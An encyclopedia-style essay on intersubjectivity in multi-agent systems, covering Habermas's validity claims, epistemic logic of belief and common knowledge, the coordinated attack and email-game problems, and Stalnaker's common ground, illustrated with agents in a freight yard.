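# Intersubjectivity in multi-agent systems: agreement, sincerity and appropriateness in communication between agents

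## What intersubjectivity means and what a speaker vouches for

Intersubjectivity is the relation between agents who share a view and can take account of each other's views of it. It matters wherever agents, whether people, programs or robots, act on their own information and have to coordinate. Computer scientists call such a group a multi-agent system. Its members learn much of what they know through messages, and a message is only as useful as the hearer's grounds for relying on it. Philosophers of language, logicians, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied what those grounds could be.

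In a freight yard, agent *a* watches the loading docks and agent *b* dispatches trucks. Agent *a* tells *b* that dock 3 is free. Before sending a truck there, *b* can ask whether the dock is in fact free, whether *a* believes that it is, and whether *a* was entitled to send the message.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same message. If a truck backed in just after *a* last looked, the message is false, though *a* believes it and reporting on docks is *a*'s job. If *a* thinks the dock is occupied but reports it free so that *b*'s truck gets stuck in a queue, and the dock has since emptied, the message is true but *a* meant to mislead *b*. A cleaning robot that rolls past may report correctly and honestly that dock 3 is free without being entitled to announce free docks, perhaps because the yard manager is holding that one for a refrigerated load. Fresher camera data would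 help *b* in the first case but not in the robot's.

The word "intersubjectivity" became established in philosophy through Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. In his *Cartesian Meditations*, Husserl started from a single conscious subject and tried to explain how it comes to share a world with others. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought this attempt failed and that language was a better starting point. The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), the English edition of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1971, traces the argument. Habermas also rejected a view he found in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, that speakers mean the same thing because they respond alike to their surroundings and observe each other doing so. Two sensors that both output "free" whenever a dock is empty would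 nearly meet that standard. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Habermas replied that using a word with a meaning involves following a rule, and that nobody follows a rule unless somebody else could in principle check whether they got it right, so parties can share a meaning only if they can correct each other.

"Intersubjectivity" has since acquired many senses, including those used by psychoanalysts and infant researchers. For agents that exchange messages, the useful sense combines agreement with awareness of that agreement. For example, *a* and *b* both believe that dock 3 is free, and each can take into account that the other believes it.

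### What a speaker does with a sentence

Habermas built his account on speech-act theory, which J. L. Austin began and John Searle developed. Austin distinguished the locution, which is the uttering of words with a certain sense and reference, from the illocution, which is what the speaker does in uttering them: reporting, warning, promising, giving permission. The perlocution is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as *b* sending a truck. Philosophers often write a speech act as *Mp*, where *p* is the content and *M* the force. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* gives the example "it is snowy in Chicago", which can be a warning to drive carefully or a plea to put off a trip. The listener may be grateful for the warning or annoyed by it, but neither reaction is part of the act of warning. In the yard, an agent that says "dock 3 is free"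 as a report needs little more than a view of the dock, while an agent that says it as a clearance to drive in needs the authority to give one.

*a* can also get *b* to act on them in two different ways. In strategic action, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, one party influences the other through its desires and fears. For example, *a* might promise *b* priority for tomorrow's docks or threaten to hold its trucks at the gate, and *b* cooperates only as long as the bargain lasts. In communicative action, *b* goes along because it freely accepts that the plan is reasonable. Habermas held that strategic talk is parasitic on communicative talk. A lie about dock 3, for instance, works only if *b* takes it for an ordinary report.

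Few commentators think Habermas proved this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Jürgen Habermas*, he redefined illocution and perlocution in a way that virtually assumes the conclusion. Critics also object that he treated strategic agents as selfish and solitary for no good reason. This objection is fair for artificial agents, since a dispatcher that calculates how to cut waiting times for the whole yard acts strategically without being selfish.

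The philosopher Joseph Heath has a better argument for a similar conclusion. According to Wright's review of Heath's 2001 book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Heath argues that agents who pursue only their own interests will start to babble as soon as those interests conflict, because a consistent vocabulary would reveal what they are about to do. This is too strong as a general result, since agents with partly shared interests can still send rough but informative messages. But it is right about outright opponents, who need something other than self-interest to keep their words meaningful.

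### The three claims

According to Habermas, a speaker who wants to reach an understanding implicitly claims that what he says is true, that he says it sincerely, and that it is right for him to say it under the norms in force. Habermas calls these validity claims. He uses "validity" more broadly than logicians, who apply it to arguments, and means that a claim deserves the hearer's acceptance. The speaker commits himself to giving reasons for these claims if asked, and the hearer is free to accept or reject them. In Habermas's terms, truth concerns the objective world of facts, rightness concerns the social world of norms and relationships, and sincerity concerns the speaker's own inner world.

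An earlier list, in Habermas's *Communication and the Evolution of Society* (1979), also required the speaker to choose a comprehensible expression. His main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), omits this requirement. Intelligibility seems more like a precondition than a fourth claim, because *b* can't accept or refuse a garbled message.

The claims rest on a theory of meaning: "We understand a speech-act when we know what makes it acceptable." So to understand *a*'s message, *b* must have some idea of how *a* could defend it, and the defence depends on what *b* challenges. If *b* doubts that dock 3 is free, *a* can offer a camera image or the gate log, which *b* can weigh as it would evidence from anyone. If *b* doubts *a*'s standing, the camera image is useless, and *a* has to cite the assignment that made it dock monitor. *b* might then dispute that assignment and ask why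 a monitor, and not the yard manager, should be releasing docks.

Habermas cares most about this last kind of dispute. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a reasonable discussion. In such a discussion, everyone with something relevant to contribute can take part, all participants have an equal voice and are free to speak honestly, and no one is under pressure. He admits that real arguments rarely meet these conditions. Designers of artificial agents usually consider only the narrower question of appropriateness, which is whether a message fits the sender's role and authority and the norms of the setting, without judging the norms themselves.

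Sincerity does not fit the pattern, because if *b* asked whether *a* really believes that dock 3 is free, an insincere *a* would also say yes. Habermas grants this. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he holds that people assess sincerity by comparing words with behaviour. A son who says he cares deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention gives grounds for doubt, though he may be deceiving himself rather than lying. Similarly, *b* can watch whether *a* sends its own trucks to dock 3. A reference-book entry, *Habermas, J*, nonetheless gives the usual formula, that speakers must be prepared to justify all three claims with reasons. For sincerity this is loose at best, because although *a* can point to its record, the evidence is the record itself, which *b* could have consulted without asking.

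### What is a validity claim?

Habermas's main defence of having exactly three validity claims is that a hearer can always reject an utterance from three standpoints, and only three. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says this begs the question and cites Andreas Dorschel's counterexample that a hearer may reject an utterance for its volume or its style. A defender could count the complaint about volume as one about rightness, since there are norms about shouting, but then the list is complete only because rightness covers whatever the other two claims don't.

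A related doubt is whether every speech act aimed at understanding raises all three claims at once. Niemi (2005), in *Habermas and validity claims*, finds three independent arguments in Habermas that it does. They are based on the structure of speech, the ways a hearer can reject a speech act, and what it takes to reach understanding. Niemi thinks only the last gives the thesis cogent support.

Habermas never defined the term "validity claim". He said that truth is a validity claim and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to truth. *What is a Validity Claim?* (Heath, 1998) gives two conditions that the analogy would have to meet.

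One is that rightness and sincerity must each be the "designated value" of some logic, meaning the value that a valid argument preserves. In ordinary logic that value is truth, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. Logics of rightness and sincerity would have to preserve those values in the same way. Sincerity looks like a poor candidate. *a* may sincerely say both that dock 3 is free and that if dock 3 is free the crane is idle, but may not have inferred from them that the crane is idle, and so may not believe it.

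Heath's other condition is that each claim must be the central notion in a theory of meaning for some class of speech acts. Many philosophers hold that understanding an assertion means knowing under what conditions it would be true. By analogy, understanding an order would mean knowing when it would be right, and understanding an avowal of feeling would mean knowing when it would be sincere. Habermas needs both conditions because together they tie understanding an utterance to knowing how to justify it.

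Heath then argues that the conditions are in tension. Words keep their meaning as they move between contexts, which seems to require one uniform logic for all speech acts, and hence one validity claim. For example, a yard may have the rule that if dock 3 is free, trucks ought to use it. From this rule and the report that dock 3 is free, it follows that trucks ought to use it. But if reports can be true while norms can only be right, the argument moves from one value to another, and we need an account of what it preserves.

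Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the Frege–Geach problem, and usually raise it against theories on which moral statements cannot be true or false. In *Habermas's Moral Cognitivism and the Frege-Geach challenge*, Finlayson raises it against Habermas, arguing that Habermas assumes moral talk follows the same syntax as factual talk but cannot explain why it does. Finlayson leaves open a deflationary solution, on which calling a statement true adds almost nothing to asserting it. Moral statements could then be true in the same way as any others.

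Wright reports a simpler argument against a separate rightness claim from Heath's 2001 book. To understand "send the truck to dock 3", *b* needs to know what it would be for the truck to be at dock 3, but not whether the order is justified. Heath concludes that people's accountability for what they say comes from socialization rather than from the meaning of their words. Socialization, backed by sanctions, disposes people to put norms ahead of their own advantage.

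This seems right, and it seriously weakens Habermas's larger project of deriving social obligation from language. It affects the three questions *b* can ask much less, since they remain distinct and call for different evidence even if only truth is part of what the message means. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, later translated the claims into commitments that software agents take on when they send a message.

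### Writing belief down

Two of *b*'s questions, whether dock 3 is free and whether *a* believes it, have a standard formal treatment, which goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way things might be. At any world *w*, an agent considers certain worlds possible, namely those that fit everything it believes there. Write $w R_a v$ if agent *a*, at *w*, considers *v* possible. Then *a* believes *p* when *p* holds in all of those worlds:

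$$w \models B_a\,p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad v \models p \ \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w R_a v.$$

If *p* holds in some of them and fails in others, *a* is unsure.

Let *p* be "dock 3 is free", and suppose that *a* has a definite opinion on the matter. That leaves four worlds.

| World | Dock 3 is | *a* believes it is | If *a* says "dock 3 is free", the message is |
|---|---|---|---|
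| $w_1$ | free | free | true and sincere |
| $w_2$ | occupied | free | false and sincere |
| $w_3$ | occupied | occupied | false and insincere |
| $w_4$ | free | occupied | true and insincere |

An agent does not consider its own beliefs mistaken, so at $w_1$ and $w_2$ the only world *a* considers possible is $w_1$, and at $w_3$ and $w_4$ it is $w_3$. Before the message, *b* considers all four worlds possible. Then *a* says that dock 3 is free. If *b* takes *a* to be sincere, it rules out $w_3$ and $w_4$. Agent *a* believes *p* in both remaining worlds, so $B_b B_a\,p$ is true: *b* believes that *a* believes the dock is free. But $B_b\,p$ is not yet true, because the dock is occupied at $w_2$. To believe *p*, *b* must also trust *a*'s eyesight and rule out $w_2$. Whether *a* was entitled to send the message is a further proposition. Including it would double the number of worlds to eight,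 and trusting *a*'s sincerity and eyesight would not make *b* any surer of it.

In this notation, *a* is sincere in saying *p* if $B_a\,p$ holds, though definitions of lying add conditions about what the speaker wants the hearer to believe.

Knowledge, $K_a\,p$, differs from belief in that nobody can know what is false. Formally, the actual world must always be among those the agent considers possible, which rules out the situation at $w_2$. Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief. If *a*'s camera froze an hour ago on a picture of an empty dock, and the dock happens to be empty now, *a* believes something true but hardly knows it. The standard logic doesn't represent how good *a*'s grounds are. It also idealises agents by assuming that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so it can't represent the *a* who never connected the dock with the idle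 crane.

Nested operators can express the difference between intersubjectivity and coincidence. Two agents with cameras on the same dock could satisfy both $B_a\,p$ and $B_b\,p$ without knowing of each other. For each to take account of the other's view, they also need at least $B_a B_b\,p$ and $B_b B_a\,p$. In the yard, $B_b B_a\,p$ holds as soon as *b* takes *a*'s message as sincere, but *a* has little reason to believe anything about *b*'s view of dock 3 until *b* replies or the truck starts to move.

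## Agreement, perceived agreement and common knowledge

Once *b* has replied, each agent has a view of the dock, a belief about the other agent's view, and a belief about what the other agent takes its view to be. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing, with Herbert Phillipson and A. Russell Lee, described these three levels in *Interpersonal Perception* (1966), a book on how couples understand and misunderstand each other.

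Suppose *a* reports that dock 3 is free and *b* believes the report. The yard's printed schedule still lists the dock as occupied, and *a* wrongly thinks *b* relies on the schedule.

| | Agent *a* | Agent *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | The dock is free | The dock is free |
| View of the other's view | *b* thinks it is occupied | *a* thinks it is free |
| View of the other's view of one's own | *b* thinks I think it is free | *a* thinks I think it is free |

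The two agents agree, because their own views match. Understanding means being right about the other's view. Here *b* understands *a*, but *a* misunderstands *b*. An agent feels understood when it thinks the other is right about its view. The test for this compares the bottom and top entries in that agent's column. Both agents feel understood, but *b* is mistaken. Realisation means being right about whether the other understands you, and the test compares the bottom entry in one column with the middle entry in the other. Agent *a* realises that *b* understands it, but *b* does not realise that *a* misunderstands it.

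An agent perceives agreement when its own view matches the one it attributes to the other agent. Here *b* perceives agreement and *a* perceives a disagreement that doesn't exist. If *a* has to decide whether to move a crane to dock 3 for *b*'s truck, it will probably leave the crane where it is.

In a larger group, the same gap can sustain a practice that hardly anyone likes. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold the opposite one. In the early 1990s, for example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Artificial agents run a similar risk if they defer to what they perceive as the majority view. Ten dispatchers could each judge a routing rule wasteful but keep following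 it because they see the other nine do so. A private poll would reveal that they agree, but each dispatcher would also need to learn the results.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Announcing the result of the poll to all ten at once would do more than telling each of them separately. To describe the difference, logicians write $E_G\,p$ when everyone in group *G* knows *p*, and call *p* mutual knowledge. If everyone also knows that everyone knows it, they write $E_G^2\,p$, and so on. Common knowledge requires every level:

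$$CK_G\,p \;=\; E_G\,p \,\wedge\, E_G^2\,p \,\wedge\, E_G^3\,p \,\wedge\, \cdots$$

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle that shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes. So she must be muddy, and she answers yes the second time. Bob reasons the same way.

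The father told the children something they could both already see. But until he spoke, Alice thought she might be clean, and in that case Bob would not have known that anyone was muddy. So $E_G\,p$ held but $E_G^2\,p$ did not. Without the announcement, the children would have kept answering no forever. Telling each child in private wouldn't have helped, because Alice would still not have known what Bob knew.

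### Rival accounts of common knowledge

The infinite formula is the hierarchical account, which the philosopher Stephen Schiffer used as his definition in 1972. It doesn't explain how finite agents could meet infinitely many conditions. David Lewis had already proposed an answer in *Convention* (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reconstructs. Lewis starts from a public basis, such as a loudspeaker announcement that dock 3 is free. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement happened, and it gives everyone reason to believe both that the others heard it and that the dock is free. If the agents also know that they share standards of reasoning, the whole hierarchy follows without anyone having to go through infinitely many steps, because *b* can work out whatever *a* can work out from the announcement, including what *a* can work out about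 *b*.

Lewis was describing reasons to believe something, which agents may have without believing it. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because what people share in this way may be false, as it would be if the loudspeaker had named the wrong dock.

The economist Robert Aumann gave a different test in 1976, as part of his theorem that agents with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement. He lists the possible states of the world and groups together the ones that an agent cannot tell apart. Suppose that *a* radios *b* whenever dock 3 is free, and that each machine automatically acknowledges everything it receives, including acknowledgements. Any transmission may fail. Let $s_0$ be the state in which the dock is occupied and *a* sends nothing. Let $s_n$ be the state in which the dock is free and the exchange stops because message number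 *n* gets lost. At $s_1$, *b* has heard nothing, just as at $s_0$. At $s_2$, *a* has sent a message and received no acknowledgement, just as at $s_1$. So the states form a chain, in which the letter shows who cannot tell the two neighbours apart:

$$s_0 \overset{b}{\sim} s_1 \overset{a}{\sim} s_2 \overset{b}{\sim} s_3 \overset{a}{\sim} s_4 \overset{b}{\sim} \cdots$$

On Aumann's account, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds at every state reachable along such a chain. Every $s_n$ connects back to $s_0$, where dock 3 is occupied, so it is never common knowledge that the dock is free, however many messages get through. Because $s_0$ is *n* steps from $s_n$, the agents have exactly *n* − 1 levels of mutual knowledge at $s_n$. A loudspeaker that both agents are certain to hear breaks the chain, because both can then tell a free dock from an occupied one.

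The logician Jon Barwise preferred a definition that refers to itself:

$$CK_G\,p \;\leftrightarrow\; E_G\,(p \wedge CK_G\,p)$$

Common knowledge of *p* is a state in which everyone knows both *p* and that they are in that state. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Although the definition refers to itself, it has a well-defined solution, the weakest condition that satisfies the equivalence. Jane Heal's example, quoted in *Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), gives the intuition. Two diners hear a loud quarrel break out at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. On a related account, the diners share a situation that includes both the quarrel and the fact that they are both aware of the situation.

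For ideal reasoners in the standard logic of knowledge, the hierarchy, Aumann's test and the fixed point all give the same result. In *Three views of common knowledge*, first published in 1988, Barwise (2016) argues that the hierarchy, the fixed point and the shared situation are not equivalent in general. He considers the fixed point the best analysis of the concept, and the shared situation useful for explaining how people use common knowledge. The accounts also differ in what they require of agents. An agent that heard the loudspeaker but draws no conclusions about the others has the reasons to believe that Lewis describes, but not the beliefs in the hierarchy. Lewis's account and the shared situation are more helpful to a designer than Aumann's test because they describe something one can build, namely a channel that everyone monitors and that everyone knows everyone monitors.

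Common knowledge can also arise without a public event. In a model by Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part, and each knows this only about themselves and the people they talk to. If they are linked in a square, each knows of three willing people, but nobody joins. Person 1 knows that person 2 is willing, but also knows that person 2 has no information about person 4, so person 1 cannot count on person 2 to join. If the same four links are rearranged so that three people all talk to each other and the fourth talks to only one of them, the three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they revolt. No one makes an announcement, but the model assumes that who talks to whom is also common knowledge.

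### The coordinated attack

The radio link presents the same difficulty that the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978 as a problem about two generals. Their divisions are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, and won't attack without being sure. So B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A is now sure that B has the plan. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through, and knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A has the same doubt about that message.

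Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages are delivered. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the procedure works with one fewer. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so the procedure would work with no messages at all. But generals who have received no messages have no plan to attack. So any procedure that ensures neither general attacks alone also ensures that neither ever attacks.

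They also prove, more generally, that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it is common knowledge that they are attacking, and that when any message may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

Reliable delivery does not guarantee common knowledge. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider a channel on which every message arrives, but after a delay of up to $\varepsilon$. The sender has to wait $\varepsilon$ to be sure that the receiver has the message, and each further round of "*a* knows that *b* knows" takes another $\varepsilon$. Even if $\varepsilon$ is a nanosecond, the agents never complete the series, because a fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same moment. No agent can know that it is common knowledge while another doesn't.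 A time stamp helps if the agents share a clock. If *a*'s message gives its sending time as *m*, then at $m + \varepsilon$ it is common knowledge that the message has arrived.

Real clocks never agree perfectly, so strictly speaking the problem returns. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The first is to describe time more coarsely, for example in rounds long enough for every message to arrive, and check that the task doesn't depend on the finer detail. The second is to weaken the requirement, for example by letting the two divisions start their attacks within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If messages always arrive within $\varepsilon$, A can send the order and attack immediately, and B can attack on receiving it.

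### Rubinstein's email game

The generals demand a guarantee. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what would happen if the parties were willing to take risks, and he found that the problem could persist. Lederman presents a version whose payoffs fit the yard. Suppose that unloading at dock 3 requires both *a*'s crane and *b*'s truck, and that the dock is free half the time. If it is free, the payoffs to *a* and *b* are:

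| | *b* sends the truck | *b* waits |
|---|---|---|
| *a* sends the crane | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| *a* waits | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The agents use the radio link with automatic acknowledgements, and each transmission fails with a probability of, say, 1%. If the dock is occupied, an agent that goes loses 2 whatever the other does. Since an agent that goes either gains 1 or loses 2, it should go only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the dock is free and the other will go too.

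At $s_0$, *a* can see that the dock is occupied, so it waits. If *b* has heard nothing, the state is either $s_0$ or $s_1$. Since $s_0$ is a hundred times as likely, *b* also waits.

Suppose that *a* has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost ($s_1$) or the acknowledgement did ($s_2$). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because an acknowledgement can get lost only if the message got through. At $s_1$ *b* waits, as we have just seen. So for *a*, the probability that *b* goes is at most 49.75%. This is less than two-thirds, so *a* waits.

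If *b* has received a message but no reply to its acknowledgement, the state is $s_2$ or $s_3$. Again the earlier state is slightly more likely, and *a* waits there, so *b* waits too. The same argument applies at every later state, so even after seventeen confirmations the agents behave as they would with the radio switched off. Rubinstein proved that this is the only behaviour compatible with common certainty that both are rational, but he thought we would expect people to act differently.

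### Common p-belief

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker notion in the same year. An agent *p*-believes something if, given its information, it assigns it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on. (Their official definition resembles the shared situation more than the hierarchy. Lederman points out that the two can differ when *p* is below 1, but they give the same answers here.)

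Suppose the yard switches off the acknowledgements, so that *a* sends a single message. When it arrives, *b* is certain that the dock is free, and *a* is 99% sure that *b* has the message. Both agents know how reliable the radio is, so it is common 0.99-belief that the dock is free. If *b* goes whenever it gets a message, *a*'s expected payoff from sending the crane is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. If *a* sends the crane, *b* does best to send the truck, so both go. About one time in a hundred when the dock is free, the message gets lost and the crane goes alone.

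With acknowledgements on, the agents know more but coordinate worse. Wherever the exchange stops, one agent thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was lost. "Dock 3 is free" is therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, and the payoffs require a *p* of two-thirds. This seems to explain the email game better than the missing levels of knowledge do, because agents without acknowledgements have fewer levels and still coordinate.

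The required *p* depends on the stakes. If going alone meant a collision with a loss 500 times the gain, an agent would need to be about 99.8% sure, and a single message over this radio would not be enough. *a* could send the message three times without asking for a reply. If failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million.

### Does common knowledge occur, and does anyone need it?

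A common objection to common knowledge is that finite minds can't hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman thinks this objection is weak, since people have infinite collections of beliefs all the time. He believes, for example, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times, for every number *n* above zero. Fagin and colleagues show that the infinite number of levels isn't the reason common knowledge is unattainable. In a system with finitely many states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite level of mutual knowledge, but unreliable messages still can't produce it.

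Uncertainty is a more serious obstacle. If *a* thinks there is any chance that *b* missed the loudspeaker announcement, *a* does not know that *b* knows, and the hierarchy fails at its second level. Lederman has since extended this worry to things that people see together. In his example, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall, and it seems obvious that they have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Because eyesight is imprecise, the mast might, for all Alice knows, look 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob would know, it might look 298 cm tall to Alice. After enough of these steps, the chain reaches a mast of 100 cm. Lederman concludes that people never have common knowledge.

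Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know of gaps that stop the chain. If Alice and Bob knew that someone had stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm, neither would consider 299 cm possible. The reply seems right about the example, and it applies well to machines, since a dock sensor that reports only "free" or "occupied" has no intermediate readings. But the sensor or the link to the other agent may be broken, so a real yard will only approximate the common knowledge that designers can stipulate in a model.

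Agents don't always need common knowledge. The generals do, because they require certainty that they will attack together. But a general who would accept a 1% risk of attacking alone could send one message and attack. The impossibility proof is still valid, though it has little bearing on the many tasks in which occasional failure is acceptable.

The email game is harder to set aside, because its agents do weigh risks. But its conclusion depends on common certainty of rationality. Lederman shows that if one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go regardless of the expected payoff, the two can coordinate after a few messages. He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a convenient assumption for modellers but generally false of people. Richmond Thomason disagrees with Lederman's appeal to a commonsense notion of rationality, and thinks we should study how people actually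 deliberate and come to share attitudes. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson get coordination by assuming that sending messages or attending to them reduces a player's payoff, so long exchanges of confirmations either don't happen or go unread.

Defenders of common knowledge can point to how differently people respond to public and private news. In a case Lederman takes from Daniel Greco, students win $10 each if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If the professor announces to the class that she grew up in Maine, they can all write "Maine". If she whispers it to each of them as a secret, they probably can't. Even if the whispers add that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, the case still seems different from an announcement. Lederman suggests that the difference might come from confusion instead of a missing level of knowledge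 about what others know. In experiments he cites, people did about as well as chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. A student who isn't sure that the others followed the whisper has a good reason not to rely on them.

### Experiments with people and with language models

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested how people respond to different levels of knowledge. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), they paired participants online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or try for a larger one that they would earn only if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns.

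The day's price of hot dogs determined whether this was worth trying, and the researchers varied what the players knew about each other's knowledge of the price. In the private knowledge group, a player learned the price from a messenger and had no reason to think the other player knew it. Two groups had shared knowledge of different depths. In one, the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but did not know that the baker knew that he knew. In the last group, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

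In remarks reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of people cooperated with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. He said the private-knowledge figure stayed low even when the researchers varied the payoffs and the number of players. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives figures of about 10% for private knowledge and just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge.

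The researchers conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that allows them to coordinate. The jump from 50% to 85% supports this, but the 50% does not fit the strict theory. Under that theory, a player with private knowledge should work alone, so a player who expects a partner to have only private knowledge should work alone too, and the same reasoning applies one level up. About half the participants took the risk anyway. The loudspeaker results also can't settle the dispute about infinite levels, because the announcement was a public event as well as a source of common knowledge, and participants may have responded only to its being public.

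For language-model agents there is so far a plan for an experiment but no data. Tianqi Song and colleagues describe it in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) included in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*. Several agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key, and have to unlock a door simultaneously. They communicate only through a transcript that all of them can read. The researchers will count the group as having approximate common knowledge when three things happen within a short period:

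- The agents' beliefs about the key match, and so do their beliefs about each other's beliefs.
- They acknowledge this to each other, with messages such as "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes their mind about the key for at least three turns.

One group of agents will chat freely, another will be prompted to state their own beliefs, and a third will also be prompted to state what the others believe and to acknowledge it. Song and colleagues expect the third group to do best, with at least 90% of beliefs aligned. But this group will be prompted to make the acknowledgements that the researchers count, so a high count would mean little. Opening the door sooner would be better evidence. The task is also easier than the generals' problem, because the shared transcript already gives the agents a public basis in Lewis's sense, provided each knows that the others read it. The researchers intend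 to try partial and unreliable channels later.

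## Common ground: what agents treat as shared

People in conversation need much less certainty than the two generals do before they act. They take some things for granted, assume that the others do too, and sort out the misunderstandings that result. Philosophers and linguists call what people take for granted in this way their common ground. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the best-known account of what it is, and the psychologist Herbert Clark the best-known account of how people build it.

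### The worlds a conversation leaves open

Stalnaker represents common ground as the set of possible worlds compatible with everything the parties take for granted. He calls this the context set, and people talk to narrow it down. In *Stalnaker on Assertion*, the philosopher Ted Sider quotes Stalnaker's 1978 rule that an assertion eliminates every world incompatible with what the speaker said, unless someone objects.

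Suppose *a* and *b* have settled nothing about dock 3. Four worlds are open, because the dock may be free or occupied and *a* may believe either. When *a* says that the dock is free and *b* does not object, the two worlds with an occupied dock are ruled out. The world in which the dock is free but *a* believes it is occupied remains open until both agents also take *a*'s sincerity for granted. Repeating the message would then be pointless, since an assertion should be true in some open worlds and false in others.

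If *b* objects that its own camera shows a truck there, all four worlds remain possible. The common ground still changes, because both agents now take for granted that *a* made the claim. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) treats a speech act as a public event, like a power cut that two people in a room both notice.

A message can also add something to the common ground without asserting it. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may answer that the sister can take a bus, but he now takes for granted that Alice has a sister. Philosophers call this accommodation. Similarly, if *a* reported that the truck at dock 3 had a flat tyre, *b* could doubt that the tyre was flat but still accept that there was a truck at dock 3, and send its own truck elsewhere.

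The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) points out that a bare set of worlds could describe two people who happen to have the same information without knowing it. Such a set also can't distinguish promises from assertions. If *a* promises to keep dock 3 free, removing the worlds in which *a* fails to do so treats the promise as a prediction. Stalnaker can answer the first objection, because he defines common ground by the attitudes of the parties and uses the set only to represent its content. Promises still require an addition to the set, such as a record of who owes what to whom.

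### Accepting without believing

Stalnaker starts from the simple idea that common ground is common belief, with the same endless series of levels as common knowledge. He then replaces belief at the first level with acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason and to ignore, at least for now, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that one believes it. But people also presume innocence out of fairness, or assume the worst in order to plan for it. Write $A_G\,p$ when everyone in the group accepts *p* for the purposes of the conversation, and $B_G$ for "everyone believes that". Then *p* is common ground when

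$$A_G\,p \,\wedge\, B_G A_G\,p \,\wedge\, B_G B_G A_G\,p \,\wedge\, \cdots$$

The higher levels remain beliefs because the parties need to know what they are all assuming. Even a liar needs the hearer to have the information required to interpret the lie.

Stalnaker tests the definition on an example adapted from Keith Donnellan. At a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. She knows that the man's cocktail glass contains Perrier, but thinks that Bob takes it for a martini. Bob also knows that it is Perrier, and thinks Alice has made a mistake, but he lets it pass because the drink doesn't matter. So neither believes that the man is drinking a martini, and each is wrong about what the other believes. Yet both accept that he is drinking one, and each believes that the other accepts this, so it is common ground. If common ground required belief, it would be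 hard to explain how Bob learns something true about the right man from Alice's sentence.

An agent can't treat common ground as evidence. Suppose *a* and *b* plan the afternoon on the assumption that dock 3 will be free by two o'clock. *b* should still check that the dock is free before sending a truck. A program that stored its common ground as a plain list of facts could easily miss the difference between what the parties assume for a plan and what they have evidence for, so it should also store the purpose for which they accept each item.

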